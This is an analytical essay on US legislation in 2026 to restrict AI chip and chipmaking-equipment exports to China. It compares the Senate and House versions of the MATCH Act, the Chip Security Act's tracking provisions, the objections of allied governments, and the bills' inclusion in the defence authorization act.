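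Compared with today's rules, the Blackwell ban would withhold almost no extra compute, because BIS already presumes it will deny export licenses for those chips. The ban would be valuable because it would stop the president from changing that policy. If it began at the end of 2026, it would last until at least mid-2028, which covers the AI Futures Project's forecast dates for a superhuman AI researcher. Under forecasts that put that milestone later, the ban looks rather short. If Nvidia's best chips kept improving at their past rate, they would be about twice as fast as they are now by the time the ban ended, and selling Blackwells might look as harmless as selling H200s did in 2025.

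The Chip Security Act is based on the premise that the existing limits do little unless someone can locate the chips. Cotton's version requires a way to track where advanced chips are, and it requires exporters to tell the government if they learn that chips have been diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March. According to Faisal, the negotiated version would let the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

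On 3 September 2026 industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out of the defence package. They argued that even the impression of growing government control would make foreign buyers distrust American technology. Roll Call, citing Axios, described Anthropic as a notable exception to the industry's lobbying. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. This weakened the groups' objection somewhat, because foreign buyers will now face some tracking whether or not the bill passes.

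Supporters of the MATCH Act openly rank equipment above chips. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that "chips matter, but the machines that make them matter more." It argues that chips, even those smuggled into China, wear out or become obsolete within a few years, whereas limits on machines restrict what China can make for much longer. The paper still calls controls on both essential.

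Putting the bills in one package means Congress doesn't have to choose between controls on chips and controls on equipment unless part of the package has to be cut. A legislator who ranks chips first can vote for it alongside one who ranks equipment first. Warren supports all three bills, and summed them up as sending China neither chips nor the equipment to make them, and tagging every chip that leaves the country.

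### How the MATCH Act defines a chokepoint

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would require the Commerce and State Departments to identify all chokepoint equipment, which is part of the debate about rankings. They would have to do this and send Congress a list within 60 days of enactment, and every year after that.

Under the bill, a machine or component is a chokepoint unless China or another country of concern already makes enough of it to meet 75 percent of demand from all those countries, and makes it to a comparable standard. The standard is comparable if chipmakers elsewhere, choosing a tool for mass production, would be as willing to choose it as the market leader's. A Chinese tool that SMIC uses only because it has no alternative does not meet this standard.

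Immersion DUV shows how demanding the test is. China bought about 90 of ASML's machines in 2024. If demand stayed at that level, Chinese makers would have to supply about 68 machines a year to pass, but Aishengna hopes to make roughly 20 in 2027. Etching and deposition tools are closer to passing. Chinese companies supplied more than 40 percent of those that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, and ChinaTalk considers their technology at or near the level that advanced chips require. Some types of tool might already pass, but most probably would not.

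This definition of a chokepoint is broader than the one most analysts use. The test covers whether China can make a tool now, but not how soon it could learn to. The list would therefore include both an EUV machine that China may not be able to replace until the late 2030s and an etching tool it could copy in two years. The test also leaves out how much compute a control would withhold, what it would cost allied companies and whether Beijing would retaliate. Patel and colleagues would have exempted the etching tools that are easier to copy, but the Senate text gives the agencies little room to do so.

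The bill puts some tools on the list whatever the agencies find. These are all immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etching tools, cobalt deposition tools, the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in stacked memory, and everything that already needs a licence for export to anywhere in China. The agencies could exempt only tools in a further group that now faces lighter controls.

The nearest thing to an official US ranking would therefore be an unordered list. The public might not see it, because the Senate text requires a notice that the agencies have sent the list to Congress but does not require them to publish it.

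### Five chipmakers and their suppliers

The Senate text also targets the factories of five Chinese chipmakers: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Suppliers would need a licence to send those factories almost anything made with American technology, and the government's policy would be to refuse. CNAS notes that such restrictions would be new for Hua Hong and CXMT.

The same ban would cover every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, which would achieve much of what Patel and colleagues wanted on parts. Japanese firms could no longer replace the American components that Chinese toolmakers had lost. The ban would also cover the five chipmakers' subsidiaries, affiliates and joint-venture partners, and organisations that have research agreements with them. For these companies, Congress would enact a broader restriction than the affiliates rule that the administration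 suspended.

Foreign-owned fabs that already operate in China would be exempt. This protects allied chipmakers with factories there, but toolmakers would still have a reason to keep staff and spare parts in the country.

Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls on sales and servicing. If an ally did not and the agencies certified that diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's exports. The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking concrete steps. An ally that later adopted its own controls could have the American ones lifted.

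### How the equipment bill changed

In June Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, proposed a different version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). ChinaTalk described the two chambers' bills as identical in substance, but the June text differs from the Senate's in ways that matter:

| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
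|---|---|---|
| Equipment always on the list | Everything already controlled countrywide, all immersion DUV, and three other groups of tools | Two existing categories of controlled tools, and one type of lithography machine |
| Test for other equipment | China cannot meet 75 percent of demand with comparable tools | China does not make comparable tools in "high volume", which the agencies define |
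| Chipmakers | Five named companies and their partners; any Chinese-owned advanced fab | Any Chinese-owned advanced fab; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC if US rules already restricted them |
| Servicing | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Expiry | None | Five years |

The lithography entry in the June list appears to cover older immersion DUV machines, because the amendment removes a limit based on how accurately a machine aligns one exposure with the next. But the list no longer names the tools for stacking memory. Some may fall under the categories it keeps, and the agencies could add others. Still, the amendment weakened the guarantee that the tools CXMT needs to make more HBM will be controlled. Controlling those tools would probably restrict Chinese AI chip production sooner than controlling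 anything else on the list.

The June text is more specific about parts. It requires the agencies to assess items such as the chucks that hold wafers in place, DUV light sources, optics, lasers and certain power generators. If they decide that one of these is not a chokepoint, they must explain their method and certify that the government has no information suggesting otherwise. Leaving a part off the list would therefore require more justification than adding it.

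This is the best evidence that an analyst's ranking can change what legislators write. The parts resemble those that the Action Plan, Ball and SemiAnalysis said the controls were missing. The text also cites General Prohibition 10, an existing rule that McGuire had recommended to Congress seven months earlier, as one way to restrict servicing. The match is close, though other people may have suggested these ideas too.

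The later deadline would give China more time to stockpile. At its 2024 pace, China would buy about 37 immersion machines in 150 days and 59 in 240 days. The additional 22 machines are about as many as Aishengna hopes to produce in 2027. ASML may not have that many to spare, but a buyer who knew the date of a ban would have good reason to ask for them.

The five-year limit could matter more. If Congress passed the June version at the end of 2026, the controls on allied exports would begin in the second half of 2027 and might not affect Chinese AI until at least 2030. The law would expire at the end of 2031. The Commerce Department could keep the controls after that, but a president could also trade them away, which the sponsors were trying to prevent.

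The June text also removes a finding that equipment controls are "one of the United States most effective defenses" of its lead in chip technology. The finding had no legal force, but it was the closest the bill came to stating a ranking.

The version negotiators settled on in December seems to borrow from both. Faisal reports that it restores the 150-day deadline and requires companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools, instead of an outright ban. McGuire told Reuters that the bill was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

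After the change on servicing, the law's effect depends largely on the officials who review the licences. If they refuse most applications, Chinese fabs will lose nearly as much of ASML's help as they would under a ban. If they decide case by case, they will probably approve many, judging by past decisions.

Even a complete ban might not keep the machines from running. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and the fabs could employ those people directly. Spare parts are a harder problem. A DUV machine needs a new laser from time to time, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, and the bill's wording is unclear on whether they could still deliver one, though RSLaser, a Beijing company, might offer a substitute. The parts provisions may therefore matter more than the better-known provisions on servicing.

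### The allies' objections

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary", according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). He argued that existing rules and agreements were enough, and that Europeans must decide their own economic future. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill.

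The Dutch claim that existing rules are enough is weaker than the Dutch objection on sovereignty. ASML sold almost $3 billion of equipment in 2024 to Chinese companies that Washington had already restricted, and American toolmakers could not have made many of the equivalent sales. The sovereignty objection is stronger because, under the bill, an ally can avoid American controls on its exports only by adopting the controls Washington wants. The ally is mostly choosing which government imposes the controls.

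Morningstar estimated that the bill could also threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's Chinese sales, or 15 to 21 percent of its 2025 worldwide sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the figure at up to $9 billion. But Morningstar thought ASML could sell most of those machines to other customers because demand is so strong. If that is right, the bill would cost ASML much less now than in a slump, and redirecting machines during a shortage would also make it easier for American chipmakers to get them.

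Japan has similar interests. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) notes that Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could lose sales. The Senate version would be particularly awkward for Tokyo Electron because it names CXMT, the customer that Japanese lobbying reportedly helped keep off the Entity List.

Part of the sponsors' reply is in the bill. The Senate text calls a diplomatic agreement the best and most sustainable way to align controls, and recommends positive incentives to get one. Washington would act alone only if that failed. The June amendment puts more weight on fairness to American companies. For commercial as well as security reasons, it forbids any extension of the deadline that would harm their technological lead over allied competitors.

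Some supporters of the MATCH Act accept that it will cause friction with allies but doubt it will do lasting damage. CNAS argues that the alliances have already survived bigger shocks, and that selling machines to China helps it become self-sufficient anyway because its engineers learn from them. ChinaTalk considers a worrying precedent from 1982, when President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act is different because the allies have had years of warning and would lose revenue, not energy security. They have also tacitly let Washington use its foreign direct product rule against smuggling.

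The allies have a better complaint about inconsistency, because Washington wants them to give up sales to China while Nvidia could still make some. CNAS concedes that this is a lot to ask and recommends tighter chip controls to win the allies over. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to sell chips to China but withhold tools, because the US can't withhold many of the tools on its own. The AI Overwatch Act's chip controls could therefore help the MATCH Act's tool controls succeed, whichever controls matter more.

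### Why Congress wants a statute

All three bills would limit the president's freedom to bargain. ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act to the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which guaranteed continued arms sales to Taiwan when President Carter was establishing relations with Beijing. Later presidents could negotiate about much else, but the law set a minimum. If Congress sets a minimum for equipment controls, a future administration could not trade immersion DUV machines for magnets as easily as this one traded design software.

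A president may even find this useful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the economic talks with China, told Congress that with another China bill, it helped to be able to say "I'm happy to refer things to the Hill." Beijing might then be less angry at the White House.

Beijing might equally decide that it does not care which branch of the US government is responsible. In July it denounced the plan to put the three bills in the defence package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its truces on rare earths, gallium and germanium expire in January 2027, so a law passed in December would give it an early chance to respond, although the equipment rules would still be months away.

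ChinaTalk also expects this administration to find some room for deals in how strictly it interprets and enforces the law. The softer servicing provision would make that easier.

### The defence bill as of 9 December 2026

The three bills are in the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's 2026 version in July because of the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). By September Senate Republicans had agreed to put the chip measures in a large package of amendments, but the defence bill was delayed until after the November elections.

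The measures still needed the support of Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that he first signalled support on 3 December. Shortly afterwards, Scott opened a hearing with Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had rehired as chief executive after his resignation in November.

The Business Times credits renewed criticism of Huang and Nvidia with persuading lawmakers to back the package. The scandal probably explains why Scott agreed when he did, though the hearing itself can't, since he signed off before it began. But the sponsors had written the bills months earlier, and much of the bills' support came before the scandal. In 2025 Nvidia was able to get a milder chip bill removed, but a year later it could not stop a tougher one from reaching the final House text. Over that year, the case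 for ranking chips first had become stronger as forecasters came to expect advanced AI sooner, but Nvidia had also become much harder to defend.

The scandal is an even weaker explanation for the equipment bill, the MATCH Act. Smuggled Nvidia chips are a reason to track chips and perhaps to ban their sale, but they have little bearing on whether ASML should service a machine at SMIC. Even so, the chip scandal seems to have won the bill votes.

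On the morning of 8 December, IO+ reported that the equipment bill might be delayed until 2027. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said that the bill was too broad and that Congress might not have time to amend it. That evening, House Republicans released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and Shepardson and Freifeld and The Business Times both reported that it included all three bills. This makes a delay less likely than Gallego suggested, but still possible. As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on the final text, though the House could vote within days.

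If a measure has to be dropped, the equipment bill, the MATCH Act, looks most likely to go. The measure dropped in 2025 was the one Nvidia opposed. Allied governments are the MATCH Act's most determined opponents, and Gallego has doubts about its breadth. Many people who rank the controls put equipment first, but it is the hardest layer for Congress to restrict because so much of the cost would fall on foreign companies.
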